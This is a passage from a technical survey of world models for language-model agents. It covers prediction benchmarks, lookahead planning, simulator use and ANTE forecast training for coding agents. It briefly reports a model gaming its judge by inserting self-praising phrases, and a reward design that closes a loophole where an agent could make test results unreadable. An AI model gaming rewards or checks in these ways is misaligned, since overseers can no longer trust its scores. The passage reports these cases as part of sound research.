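These are average marks, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58% of predictions were right. Factual accuracy scored lowest of the five qualities, and web search scored lowest of the environments. A model can easily produce a realistic-looking page of search results, but it often can't predict the actual results.

Three judges ranked the predictors in nearly the same order, though some were stricter than others. Judges can still reward the wrong things. During training, the Qwen team's model learned to raise its marks by inserting phrases that praised its own output, and the team had to add automatic checks. Judges may also be too generous to predictions with events that didn't happen. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) guards against this by having its judge mark a prediction wrong if, for example, the agent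 only walks to a cupboard but the prediction says the cupboard also opens.

Newer models have not clearly scored higher on this benchmark. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in October 2026, scored 55.8 for the terminal and 65.9 for software engineering, close to the June scores for GPT-5.4. The terminal score rose to 65.4, without any training, when the model could consult notes compiled from 20 earlier terminal sessions and keep a record of the current state. As with the tutorials, information about the particular environment made a large difference.

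### Questions about the environment as a whole

A model might predict ordinary steps well and still not understand how an environment works. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* using AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds with unfamiliar rules. A person or model first explores a world with no goal, then has to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule changes, or reach a given arrangement.

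One study compared 517 people with five models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The human score was higher in every world and on every type of task. But that score was the 80th percentile of about 20 people's attempts at each problem, so it represents a person who is trying hard, and the average participant did worse. Each model had only one attempt at each problem.

The way people explored may explain part of the gap. They used about an eighth of their actions to reset the world and another eighth to wait and see what would happen, while no model used more than 7% for both combined. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone checking a guess would. The models also cited evidence against a learned rule in their written reasoning and then applied the rule anyway.

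This kind of test catches misunderstandings that single-step scores miss, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may have explored badly, learned the wrong rule, or learned the right rule and planned badly. The worlds are also small and artificial, so the results may not carry over to a model working with familiar software.

### Which results are hard to predict

The changes that an action causes indirectly are often the hardest to predict. In one of the ByteSized32 games, the agent turns on a tap, which is a direct change, and the cup in the sink then fills by itself, which is an indirect one. GPT-4 predicted up to 77.1% of the direct changes but at most 49.7% of the indirect ones. When it had to predict both at once, it often left out indirect changes that it could predict when asked about them alone. The broken sales report in the shop example is also an indirect change.

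Arithmetic caused many of the other errors. GPT-4 handled simple on/off properties well but made mistakes with temperatures and with how long something had been too hot. These results are from 2024. Current models are much better at arithmetic, so this weakness has probably shrunk.

Hidden state is a more lasting difficulty, because the agent may not have read the information it needs. Deleting a file may print nothing, and the effect appears only when something tries to open the file many steps later. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could infer hidden facts in a strategy game with several computer-controlled civilisations. One task in the October 2026 tests was to work out hidden settings, such as how often disasters happen, from reports of the game so far. On a scale where 0 is an uninformed baseline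 and 0.93 is about the best possible score, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.13 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.16. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.52 when it also had tools and a manual for the game.

GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities in the game, such as a civilisation's wealth, yet it did no better than the baseline at ranking the civilisations by traits such as aggression. A model can forecast a quantity by extending its recent trend, but that doesn't help when an action breaks the trend. Most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but all eleven misjudged the sizes so badly that they would have scored higher by predicting no effect.

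Other people are hard to predict for similar reasons, since their aims and moods are mostly hidden. Language models also tend to imagine people who are easier to deal with than real ones. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real participants, in which many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving. An agent predicting a customer's response could similarly expect a calm reply to a message that will start an argument.

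### Prompted and fine-tuned predictors

Most of the scores so far come from prompted models, which have only instructions and perhaps a few examples to go on. A fine-tuned predictor has had further training on transitions from the environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, compared the two kinds by exact match, in December 2025. They trained small models on 40,000 runs from each text game and 70,000 from WebShop, a simulated online shop. For StableToolBench, a collection of tool calls, they used 160,000 examples. These are three of the results, in percent:

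| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

The fine-tuned model is far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much more accurate in all three environments. Some of its advantage comes from knowing how each environment words its responses, because a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the response exactly. GPT-5's score on ALFWorld rose from 35% to 67% with only three examples, which probably taught it more about the wording than about how household objects behave. The fine-tuned model's near-perfect ALFWorld score also depended on a full description of the starting state, which an agent wouldn't have. Training helped less in WebShop, where much of the state stays hidden and search results vary widely.

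### From one step to twenty

An agent that plans several steps ahead bases each prediction on the one before. If each prediction is right with probability p, and errors are independent, all n predictions in a chain are right with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, that is about 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. For a twenty-step chain to be right 90% of the time, each step would have to be about 99.5% accurate. Wang, Todd and colleagues used the same calculation to argue that GPT-4's single-step accuracy of 59.9% would fall below 1% after ten steps.

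The calculation doesn't apply to an agent that predicts one step, acts and then reads the real observation, because each new prediction starts from a correct record. Even when an agent predicts a long chain of steps, errors are rarely independent. Suppose a predictor makes 20 errors across 20 tasks of 20 steps each, so it is right on 95% of steps. If all the errors fall in one unusual task, 95% of the chains are perfect, but if every task contains one error, none are. If the errors were independent, about 36% would be perfect.

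Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether prediction errors affect an agent's success. They let agents work entirely inside a predictor, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' success rate when working in the real environment from the start. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B predicted only 70.6% of single steps exactly. If errors were independent, it would get ten steps in a row exactly right only about 3% of the time. Yet the ratio averaged 0.92, presumably because many mismatches were differences in wording or details the agent didn't need. In WebShop the ratio was 0.67, although the single-step score was higher.

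Errors can also do more damage than they would if they were independent. In the October 2026 experiments by Long and colleagues, an agent completed 93% of 100 ALFWorld tasks in the real environment and 97% inside a prompted predictor. When the researchers took the agent's actions from the predictor and replayed them in the real environment, only 3% of the tasks succeeded. In a typical failure, the agent used the command "put" to place a box of tissues, but the real game only accepts "move". The predictor reported that the box was in place, and every later prediction was consistent with that error. Most ALFWorld tasks involve placing an object somewhere, so an error about this one command can make nearly all of them fail. When the researchers gave the predictor notes from 40 earlier runs and a record of the current state, it correctly reported that nothing had happened, the agent found the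 right command, and 85% of the replays succeeded.

### The few steps that decide a task

The failure in the tissue box example came from one wrong prediction at the step that mattered. At such steps, common measures of accuracy can rank a worse prediction above a better one. Huang, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Beyond State Consistency* (April 2026) by removing content from correct observations. Sometimes they removed things the agent didn't need, such as irrelevant products on a shop's page, and sometimes only the item the agent was about to use.

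A measure of word overlap gave the harmless altered version of the observation 0.80 and the harmful one 0.96, because the harmful version was missing only a single item and so lost fewer words. GPT-4o, judging only the content, also scored the harmful version higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.47 for the harmless one. Exact matching gave both versions zero. Huang and colleagues' measure gave the harmless version 0.76 and the harmful one 0.10. It uses a fixed language model to estimate how likely the agent's recorded next action is after the real observation and after the altered one, and lowers the score as the two estimates diverge. The score depends on the choice of language model and covers only one next action, but it reflects whether the missing text would have changed the agent's decision.

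The same problem appears over whole tasks. A fine-tuned predictor matched 79% of WebShop observations exactly. But of the tasks an agent built on Qwen3-8B could complete in the real shop, only 34.5% still succeeded when the agent chose its actions inside the predictor and the researchers replayed them in the real shop. For GPT-5 the figure was 73%. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) therefore argues for evaluating world models by the decisions they help an agent make.

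Most of an agent's steps on the invoice software are searches, file reads and test runs that change nothing important. If it takes 40 steps and mispredicts only the result of its edit to `parse_date`, which breaks the sales report, its accuracy is still 97.5%. A more informative test would score edits, deletions and messages separately from routine steps, and count how many of the harmful ones the agent predicted correctly.

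## Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes

A PreAct agent picks an action first and predicts its result afterwards. An agent can also predict the results of several actions and use the predictions to choose among them, which researchers call lookahead. At each step:

1. The model proposes several candidate actions.
2. A world model, which may be the same language model, predicts the result of each one.
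3. A scorer, usually a language model with a different prompt, rates each predicted result against the goal.
4. The agent executes the candidate with the best score, reads the real result and starts again.

If o is the current observation, g the goal and A the set of candidates, the agent executes

a* = argmax over a in A of score(g, predict(o, a))

The survey by Li and colleagues calls this pattern propose–simulate–score. If every prediction and score takes its own model call, an agent considering four candidate actions needs at least nine calls per step, compared with one for an ordinary agent.

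### One wrong prediction in a web shop

Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a red kettle for under £30. The agent is looking at a page of toasters, and the search box still contains the word "toaster". The scorer gives each predicted result 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it makes progress towards completing it, and 0 otherwise. It scores each result four times, and the program averages the scores.

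| Candidate action | Predicted result | Score | Real result | Score for the real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type "red kettle" in the search box | A list of red kettles | 0.5 | A search for "toasterred kettle", which finds nothing | 0 |
| Open the "Kettles" category | A list of all kettles | 0.375 | The same | 0.375 |
| Open the "Deals" page | A mixture of offers | 0.125 | The same | 0.125 |

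The agent types in the search box instead of opening the category because of one wrong prediction. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined 50 wrong predictions about websites and found this same mistake. In 26% of the cases, the predictor misunderstood how part of a page worked. In 42% it invented something, such as a product the shop didn't sell, and in 24% the prediction was true but too vague to be useful.

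### Two web agents from 2024

WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, uses the scoring scale from the kettle example. In its main version GPT-4o does every job. It proposes actions, discards the irrelevant ones, describes what each remaining action would change on the page and scores the descriptions. Gu and colleagues compared it with a reactive agent, which simply picks an action, and on one benchmark with tree search, which tries actions on the actual site and goes back when they lead nowhere. These are the success rates in percent:

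| Benchmark | Tasks | Reactive | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (simulated sites) | 233 | 17.6 | 23.6 | 26.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 100 | 26.0 | 37.0 | – |
| Mind2Web-Live (live sites) | 104 | 20.2 | 25.0 | – |

Tree search did best where the researchers could run it, but to backtrack it has to reset the site and repeat earlier actions, and a live shop can't be reset. It was also the slowest method on the simulated shopping site, where a task took the reactive agent 88 seconds on average, WebDreamer 179 and tree search 786. WebDreamer took 4.5 real steps per task, no more than the reactive agent, so its extra time went on predicting and scoring.

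WebDreamer did best when it predicted only one step ahead. With two or three steps, it still beat the reactive agent, but by less. To look two steps ahead, the model had to predict its own next action on a page it had only predicted, and it tended to invent a convenient button. Every candidate action then seemed to lead to a good outcome, so the scorer had little basis for ranking them.

Chae and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B as a separate predictor, using 14,000 steps from WebArena. It describes only what an action would change, and a second trained model scores the description. Success on WebArena rose from 12.8% to 16.6% with GPT-4o proposing the actions, and from 9.4% to 13.5% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A tree search agent reached 19.2%, but it took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for their agent, and cost 6.8 times as much. Chae and colleagues attribute the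 difference in cost to the images that the tree search agent processes, so not all of the saving comes from predicting the results of actions instead of trying them.

The benefit also depended on how familiar the websites were to the predictor. On Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks, adding a predictor to an existing agent raised success from 15.3% to 25.4% for new tasks on familiar websites, but only from 9.5% to 10.1% for unfamiliar kinds of website.

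### How much the predictions contribute

A lookahead agent predicts outcomes and also reconsiders its candidate actions before acting, so either could explain its advantage over a reactive agent. To separate the two, both 2024 papers tested an agent that scored the candidates without predicting anything. Gu and colleagues found that scoring alone gave a small part of WebDreamer's gain. On 200 WebArena tasks, Chae and colleagues measured a success rate of 18% without predictions and 22% with their trained predictor, a difference of eight tasks. When they replaced the trained predictor with GPT-4o-mini and two examples, success was 17.5%, so those predictions did not help. Success fell to 14.5% when the predictions described the whole page instead of the changes.

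These tests are flawed because removing the prediction also removes text about each candidate, and that text might help the scorer even if it is wrong about the future. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) kept a planner like WebDreamer's fixed and changed only the note that the scorer read about each candidate. The experiment used 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, for which a planning program could work out the best action. Each decision had four candidates, one of which was impossible in the current state. The same model wrote the notes and did the scoring. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which it chose the best action.

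| Note about each candidate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its predictions, swapped between candidates | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

The scorer did better with true results and worse with swapped predictions, so it was clearly using the notes, but the model's own predictions made no difference. The scorer mainly needed information on whether an action would work at all, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed. The two larger models correctly predicted more of the failures, but mostly for impossible actions that they would have ranked last without the prediction.

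In one decision, Llama-3.1-8B was already at a bin where it had just observed the CD required for its task. Without predictions, it scored taking the CD, the best action, at 7.34 out of 9 and going to the bin at 6.82. It then predicted that going to the bin would reveal the CD, which raised that action's score to 7.47 and made it the top choice. Going to the bin would have changed nothing, and the action scored 5.04 when the scorer was given the true result.

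Over whole tasks, however, Qwen3.8-27B completed 81.3% of 134 new games when it scored the actions alone and 90.3% when it also read its own predictions, about as many as with true results (88.8%). But most of the predictions were wrong about where things were. Chen and Chen also tried notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen at the place in question, and these gave two thirds of the gain. The predictions seem to have worked largely as reminders that kept the agent from going back to places it had already searched.

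This result comes from one simulated household in which a quarter of the candidate actions were impossible by design, so it may not carry over to websites. It fits the earlier ablations, in which predictions from an untrained small model added nothing. It also suggests that predictions help when they contain information the acting model lacks, since Llama-3.1-8B's choices improved by 5 points when it was given predictions from Qwen3.8-27B.

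### Choosing between tool calls

Lookahead also suits tool calls that the agent can't undo, such as payments. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained a small Cohere model to write tool calls and to predict what a call would return, a method they named DyMo, for dynamics modelling. The model writes k candidate calls, estimates the probability that each will pass the benchmark's check, and outputs the one most likely to pass. Each candidate requires one extra short prediction.

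An early version of the model made correct calls for 73% of requests, but its judgments of whether a call would pass were correct 94% of the time. (Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored about 71%.) A model that judges calls better than it writes them can benefit from writing several candidates and choosing among them. The final version answered 84.3% of test requests correctly with one candidate, 86.7% with two and 88.2% with eight. Using 64 candidates added only another 0.2 points. Choosing each attempt from eight candidates improved consistency more, raising pass^8, the chance that eight attempts at the same request all succeed, from 75.6% to 86.1%.

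Guo and colleagues also let the model refuse a request if no candidate call had a predicted chance of success above 92%. About 94.5% of the calls it made were then correct. It refused 24% of requests when it generated one candidate and 13% when it generated 64, and many of the calls it rejected would have worked. The model rarely failed by the end of training, which left few recent failures to learn from. The predictor was also trained on logs of the same benchmark's checker, on single-turn requests. A developer with years of logs from one system could train a similar predictor, but not for a tool that is new to the agent.

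*Seer* (2026) applies the idea to research agents, using a simulator to predict the response to each call before the agent makes a real one. In *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026), the agent worked out its entire plan in simulation. It proposed tool calls, a language model made up plausible responses, and the agent used them to revise its plan. It then executed the plan without further changes. The 24 tasks each needed tools from two or three providers, and another language model graded the work out of 100. The table compares ReAct with the simulating agent that had the best overall score.

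| Planning model | Agent | Choice of tools | Accuracy of parameters | Task fulfilment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | ReAct | 41.5 | 31.3 | 46.8 | 36.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Best simulating agent | 59.6 | 61.0 | 32.8 | 44.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ReAct | 64.0 | 52.4 | 66.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best simulating agent | 70.9 | 59.8 | 41.8 | 52.1 |

The simulating agents made better calls but completed less of the work, and with the stronger planner the plain agent scored higher overall. Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that the benchmark undervalues efficiency, since ReAct with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 30 real calls per task and the simulating agents made between one and eight. They add a measure that favors few calls and few failures, and on it the best simulating agent comes out ahead. But that measure also gives a perfect score to the agent with the lowest overall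 score on the original benchmark, because it made hardly any calls. Fulfilment was probably low because an agent that can't revise its plan after a real response has to get everything right in advance, and its predictions can't include facts available only from the real tools.

With gpt-oss-120b, the simulating agents also used more tokens (pieces of text) than ReAct, between 83,000 and 302,000 per task compared with 50,000.

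### More candidates, and a better judge

Two systems from autumn 2026 kept to one-step predictions and read the real result after each action. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, let the agent propose up to eight actions. An evaluator gives each predicted result a cost C from 0 to 100, where lower is better, and the program turns the costs into weights:

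w_k = exp(−C_k / λ) / Σ exp(−C_j / λ)

With λ = 10, the value they used, an action with a cost of 10 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a cost of 40. A final prompt shows the model all the predictions and weights and asks it to decide. It took the top-weighted action about 80% of the time, and it could also write a new one. The system stores lessons from earlier steps and uses them both to propose actions and to predict results. These are the success rates on the first attempt, in percent:

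| Model | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, lookahead | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 20.1 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.9 | 28.4 | 34.4 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.8 | 64.9 | 52.2 | 56.7 |

Comparing alternatives explains little of the very large gains on ALFWorld. With Gemma and only one candidate per step, the system completed 60.4% of the ALFWorld tasks and 43.3% of the ScienceWorld tasks. Using eight candidates added seven of the 134 ALFWorld tasks and three of the 90 ScienceWorld tasks, and two candidates did slightly worse than one. The stored lessons don't explain most of the ALFWorld gain either, since the system scored 56.7% without them. The remaining possible explanations are the separate round of reasoning before the proposals, the prediction itself and the second chance to decide, and the main experiments don't separate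 their effects. Each step took 6.7 seconds, 13 times as long as with ReAct.

Lu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the chosen action can be, on average, than the best one available:

expected extra cost ≤ selection gap + coverage gap + 2ε + λ ln N

N is the number of candidates, and ε is the largest error in the predicted costs. The coverage gap is how far the best candidate falls short of the best possible action, and the selection gap is how much worse the final decision is than the weights imply. With eight candidates and λ = 10, the last term alone is about 21 points out of 100, so the bound is loose. It is still a useful list of what can go wrong. For example, if the agent repairing the invoices never proposes changing the invoice page, even perfect predictions about its edits to `parse_date` won't lead it to make that change.

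The scorer matters too. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual scoring prompt with a critic, a model that learns from the agent's past successes and failures how likely the agent is to succeed from a given state. They ran a small Qwen model on 274 ALFWorld games and sampled four actions from it at each step.

| How the agent chose among its four samples | Success (%) |
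|---|---|
| The most frequent action | 56.9 |
| The critic's value of the result an untrained model predicted | 61.7 |
| The critic's value of the result a trained model predicted | 66.4 |
| The critic's value of the true result | 70.4 |

The trained predictor gave most of the benefit of knowing the true result. It correctly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only about 26% of those that revealed new objects. This result looks more favourable to prediction than Chen and Chen's experiment, perhaps because the critic and the predictor had both learned from real outcomes and could provide information the agent didn't have. Some of the gain may come from the critic alone, since this comparison doesn't include a critic that scores actions without a predicted result.

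Gao and colleagues then used the same comparisons to train the agent to choose well without predicting anything when deployed. The trained agent completed 87.5% of the games, compared with 63.5% for an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with about as many real steps. Each round of training took 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours, but the agent needs no extra calls once trained.

### Giving the agent a perfect simulator

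*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wrong predictions are the main obstacle by giving agents perfect ones. They could try an action in an exact copy of their environment and see what it would do without affecting the real one. The agents ran on nine vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Their tasks were to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole, find the way to a target in a 3D scene, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes onto marked squares in the puzzle game Sokoban.

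There were three modes. In the invisible mode, the agent didn't know about the copy. In the optional mode, it could choose at each turn whether to act in the copy or for real. In the forced mode, it was instructed to simulate actions before executing them. The table gives average success in the first two modes and the share of optional-mode tasks in which the agent used the copy at least once.

| Model | Invisible | Optional | Used the copy |
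|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to perfect predictions. Llama-4-Maverick consulted the copy in nearly every task, and its performance fell the most. GPT-5's score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 on the frozen lake and from 0.06 to 0.14 in Sokoban, but its overall rise of one point could be due to chance.

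Forcing the agents to simulate lowered success further than giving them the option did, and the average across models was lower on all four tasks than with no simulator. Agents that queried the simulator more also succeeded less often. This doesn't prove that querying causes failure, because an agent that is already stuck has more reason to query.

#### How correct predictions can hurt

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help review the cases in which the simulator had changed the result and sort them by cause. One common fault was that agents tended to simulate only a single action they already favoured. On the frozen lake, an agent might simulate a step to the right, correctly find that the ice holds, and take the step, although that route ends at a row of holes. The agent needed to simulate a step in the other direction.

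Agents also misread the simulated results. These went into the same history as the real ones, so an agent could easily lose track of which moves it had actually made. Other agents discounted the simulated results and became more confident in their first idea.

In the most damaging pattern, the agent got stuck in a loop of simulating an action, changing its plan and simulating again without making progress. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, a simulated action uses one of the agent's limited turns, just as a real one does. If the experiments counted turns that way, an agent that simulated every action once would have had only half its turns left for acting. Some of the drop in the forced mode could then result from how turns were counted rather than from bad judgement.

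### Why lookahead helps in some tests and hurts in others

Forcing agents to look ahead can't be the whole explanation, because WebDreamer predicts at every step, whether or not the agent needs it, and still gained between 5 and 11 points. In WebDreamer, a program requests a prediction for each candidate action, passes all of them to a scorer and stops after one round. Qian and colleagues' agents, even in the forced mode, had to decide for themselves which actions to try and when they had seen enough. When Chen and Chen's program gave the scorer the true result of every candidate, accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points. True results seem to help when a program organises the comparison, but to bring no benefit or do harm when the agent has to organise it.

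Comparing alternatives probably also matters. On WebArena's map tasks, Chae and colleagues' basic agent succeeded 11.6% of the time. Letting the agent revise its chosen action after seeing the predicted result raised this to 13.4%, while predicting and scoring the results of several actions raised it to 22.3%. However, Lu and colleagues got most of their improvement with a single candidate action. Their system did more than ask the agent to check its own choice, since it had a separate evaluator for the candidate and a final prompt that could reject it.

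The effect of the models' age is harder to judge. Qian and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, none from Anthropic or Google, and only the two GPT-5 models, the strongest in the set, improved. Newer models may well use a simulator better, but they haven't made lookahead reliable. In the EvoBelief experiments, the imagine-then-plan agent did worse than ReAct even with GPT-5.4, and in MCP-Cosmos, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more of its work without simulation. A stronger model also makes better first choices, which leaves less for prediction to correct.

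For much software work, a developer can avoid the problem by having a program compare the options. The program could apply two candidate repairs for the invoices to separate copies of the code, run the tests on both and show the agent the results side by side. The agent would then need to predict the results only of actions that a copy can't reproduce, such as sending the corrected invoices to customers.

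## Training agents to predict before they act

Most of the agents described so far predicted outcomes because they were prompted to. Their training had not rewarded them for predicting well, and in Qian and colleagues' tests, forcing such agents to simulate their actions made them less successful. Training might change this, especially for coding agents, because they run so many tests that a developer can check thousands of their predictions without a person or another model to judge them.

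*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), short for "anticipate, then execute", trained coding agents to forecast the result of each action before taking it. These agents completed more tasks than agents with matched training and no forecasts. But an experiment from September 2026, a month before *ANTE*, gives some reason to doubt that better predictions caused the improvement.

### What an ANTE agent writes before each tool call

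At each step the agent reasons freely, then writes a short block with three parts, then requests one tool. The block contains:

1. A summary: one sentence on what the agent has established and what is still broken.
2. A forecast: whether the check it is about to run will pass, fail or give no clear verdict, and whether the command will run without crashing.
3. A decision: "trust" if the agent stands by the forecast, or "abstain" if it is unsure.

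Suppose the shop's agent has edited `parse_date` and is about to run a script that checks the sales report. It might write that blank dates now stay blank but the report is untested. It might then forecast that the script will run without errors but the check will fail, and choose "trust". Being confident that the check will fail is a good reason to choose "trust". The agent runs the script whichever word it chooses, so abstaining doesn't stop an action.

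A program then compares the script's output with the forecast. This works only for actions that run a check. When the agent searches, or reads or edits a file, it is instructed to enter "no verdict" for the check, and the program can score only the forecast about crashing. In the example runs Ge and colleagues used for the first stage of training, 13% of steps ran a check with a readable result.

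When the agent is about to edit `parse_date`, the block has no place for a forecast that the edit will break the sales report. The agent can make this forecast in its reasoning, but the program has nothing to score until the agent runs a test. Ge and colleagues introduce ANTE with the example of an agent that foresees this kind of damage from an edit to a date parser, but the training rewards such foresight only indirectly, through forecasts about later checks.

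### Learning from examples and then from results

In the first stage, the models learned the format by imitating 12,500 successful runs from stronger models. Ge and colleagues used the logged results to correct tens of thousands of forecasts in these runs. This made the forecasts unrealistically good, since they are correct even where the original agent couldn't have known the result. The models also learned to abstain on every check. The researchers had labelled every check "abstain" because a record of one run can't show whether trusting the forecast would have been wise.

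The second stage is reinforcement learning. The agent makes eight attempts at each task and learns from three signals. The first is a reward for attempts that pass the task's hidden tests. The second is a prediction loss, which makes the result that occurred more likely in future forecasts. The third is a smaller reward that depends on whether the agent trusted its forecasts about checks and whether those forecasts were right. Only the prediction loss trains the words of the forecast, while the two rewards train the decision and the action. All three signals train the reasoning.

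### When trusting a forecast pays

Suppose the agent earns a for trusting a correct forecast. The developer picks a target accuracy q and sets the penalty for trusting a wrong forecast at a·q/(1 − q). If the forecast has a probability p of being right, trusting it earns on average

p·a − (1 − p)·a·q/(1 − q)

This is zero only when p/(1 − p) equals q/(1 − q), that is, when p equals q. Trusting a forecast therefore earns a positive reward on average only if its chance of being right is above the target accuracy. With a = 1 and q = 0.75, the penalty is 3. Trusting a forecast with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and trusting one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

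If abstaining cost nothing, the agent would do best to trust only forecasts above 75%. ANTE charges for abstaining, which lowers the threshold. With a charge of 0.2, trusting is better whenever

p − 3(1 − p) > −0.2

which gives p > 0.70. At 72%, for example, trusting loses 0.12 on average, but abstaining loses 0.2. In general, the threshold is q minus the charge divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. Ge and colleagues included the charge because the agent begins the second stage by abstaining on every check, and it lets the agent start trusting its forecasts before they reach the target accuracy.

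The settings used were a reward of 0.05, a penalty of 0.0625 and a charge of 0.02, which give a target of about 56% and a threshold of about 38%. An agent that maximised this reward alone would trust some forecasts that were more likely to be wrong than right. Its instructions say that "trust" means it would act on the forecast without first reading the result, and 38% is a low standard for that. A supervisor shouldn't treat the word as a sign of high confidence.

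As exceptions to the rule, correct forecasts of a crash or of "no verdict" earn no reward. If correct "no verdict" forecasts were rewarded, the agent could earn the reward by writing its test command so that the program couldn't read the result. A trusted forecast of "no verdict" still counts as wrong if the check gives a verdict.

### Credit for single steps

This training usually gives every step of an attempt the same credit, based on whether the attempt succeeded. Ge and colleagues describe a run in which the agent added code at step 30 that broke two tests, then removed it at step 41. The run succeeded, so the training rewarded both steps equally.

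ANTE adjusts the credit for each step that runs a check. Let W be the sum of the trust rewards and penalties from that step to the end of the attempt. The training compares W with two averages from the eight attempts at the same task. V is the average over all steps where the agent made the same forecast (pass or fail), and Q is the average over those where it also made the same decision. Before some rescaling, the adjustment is

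W − ½(V + Q)

Separating the two forecasts makes the comparison fairer. A forecast that a script will reproduce a known bug may be much more likely to be correct than a forecast that a repair will work, and a single average would mix the two.

The adjustment is usually modest. In Ge and colleagues' worked example, an agent correctly trusts a forecast during an attempt that later fails, and that step still gets negative credit overall. The adjustment measures how well the agent forecast its checks, not whether its edits were good. In the repository tasks, edits get only the shared credit, so ANTE would still give steps 30 and 41 of that run the same credit. It might discourage the bad edit indirectly, if learning to forecast checks also teaches the agent what its edits do.

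### Results on coding tasks

Ge and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. They compared ANTE with an agent that wrote only the summary and one that wrote neither summaries nor forecasts. All the agents learned from the same example runs and then practised on the same tasks. For the two controls, the researchers removed mentions of forecasts from the reasoning in the example runs. The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved in one attempt after reinforcement learning, for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

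| Agent | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary or forecast | 24.4 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| Summary only | 25.2 | 43.4 | 52.4 |
| Summary and forecast, no trust reward or step credit | 25.4 | 43.6 | 54.2 |
| ANTE | 27.2 | 46.2 | 57.2 |

With the 32B model, ANTE beat the plain agent by 6.2 points. The summary accounts for 1.4 of those points, the forecast and its prediction loss for 1.8, and the trust reward with its step credit for the other 3.0. In the two smaller models, adding the forecast to the summary gained only 0.2 points, or one task. Having the agent write forecasts therefore helped little, and most of the benefit came from using them to assign credit during training.

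The results before reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. At that stage, the 32B agent solved 46.4% of the problems with forecasts and 45.8% without them, and the gaps for the smaller models were 1.0 and 1.4 points. When Ge and colleagues ran the same 32B model without the instructions for writing the block, it solved 48.8%. Having to state forecasts may have slightly hurt the largest model until reinforcement learning taught it to use them, although the difference between 46.4% and 48.8% is only 12 tasks and could be chance.

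The standard errors for the main 32B results are about one point or less, but they come from testing one trained model three times. They don't include how much the score could change if the same agent were trained again. This omission matters most at 7B, where ANTE leads by 2.8 points and its score has a standard error of 1.7.

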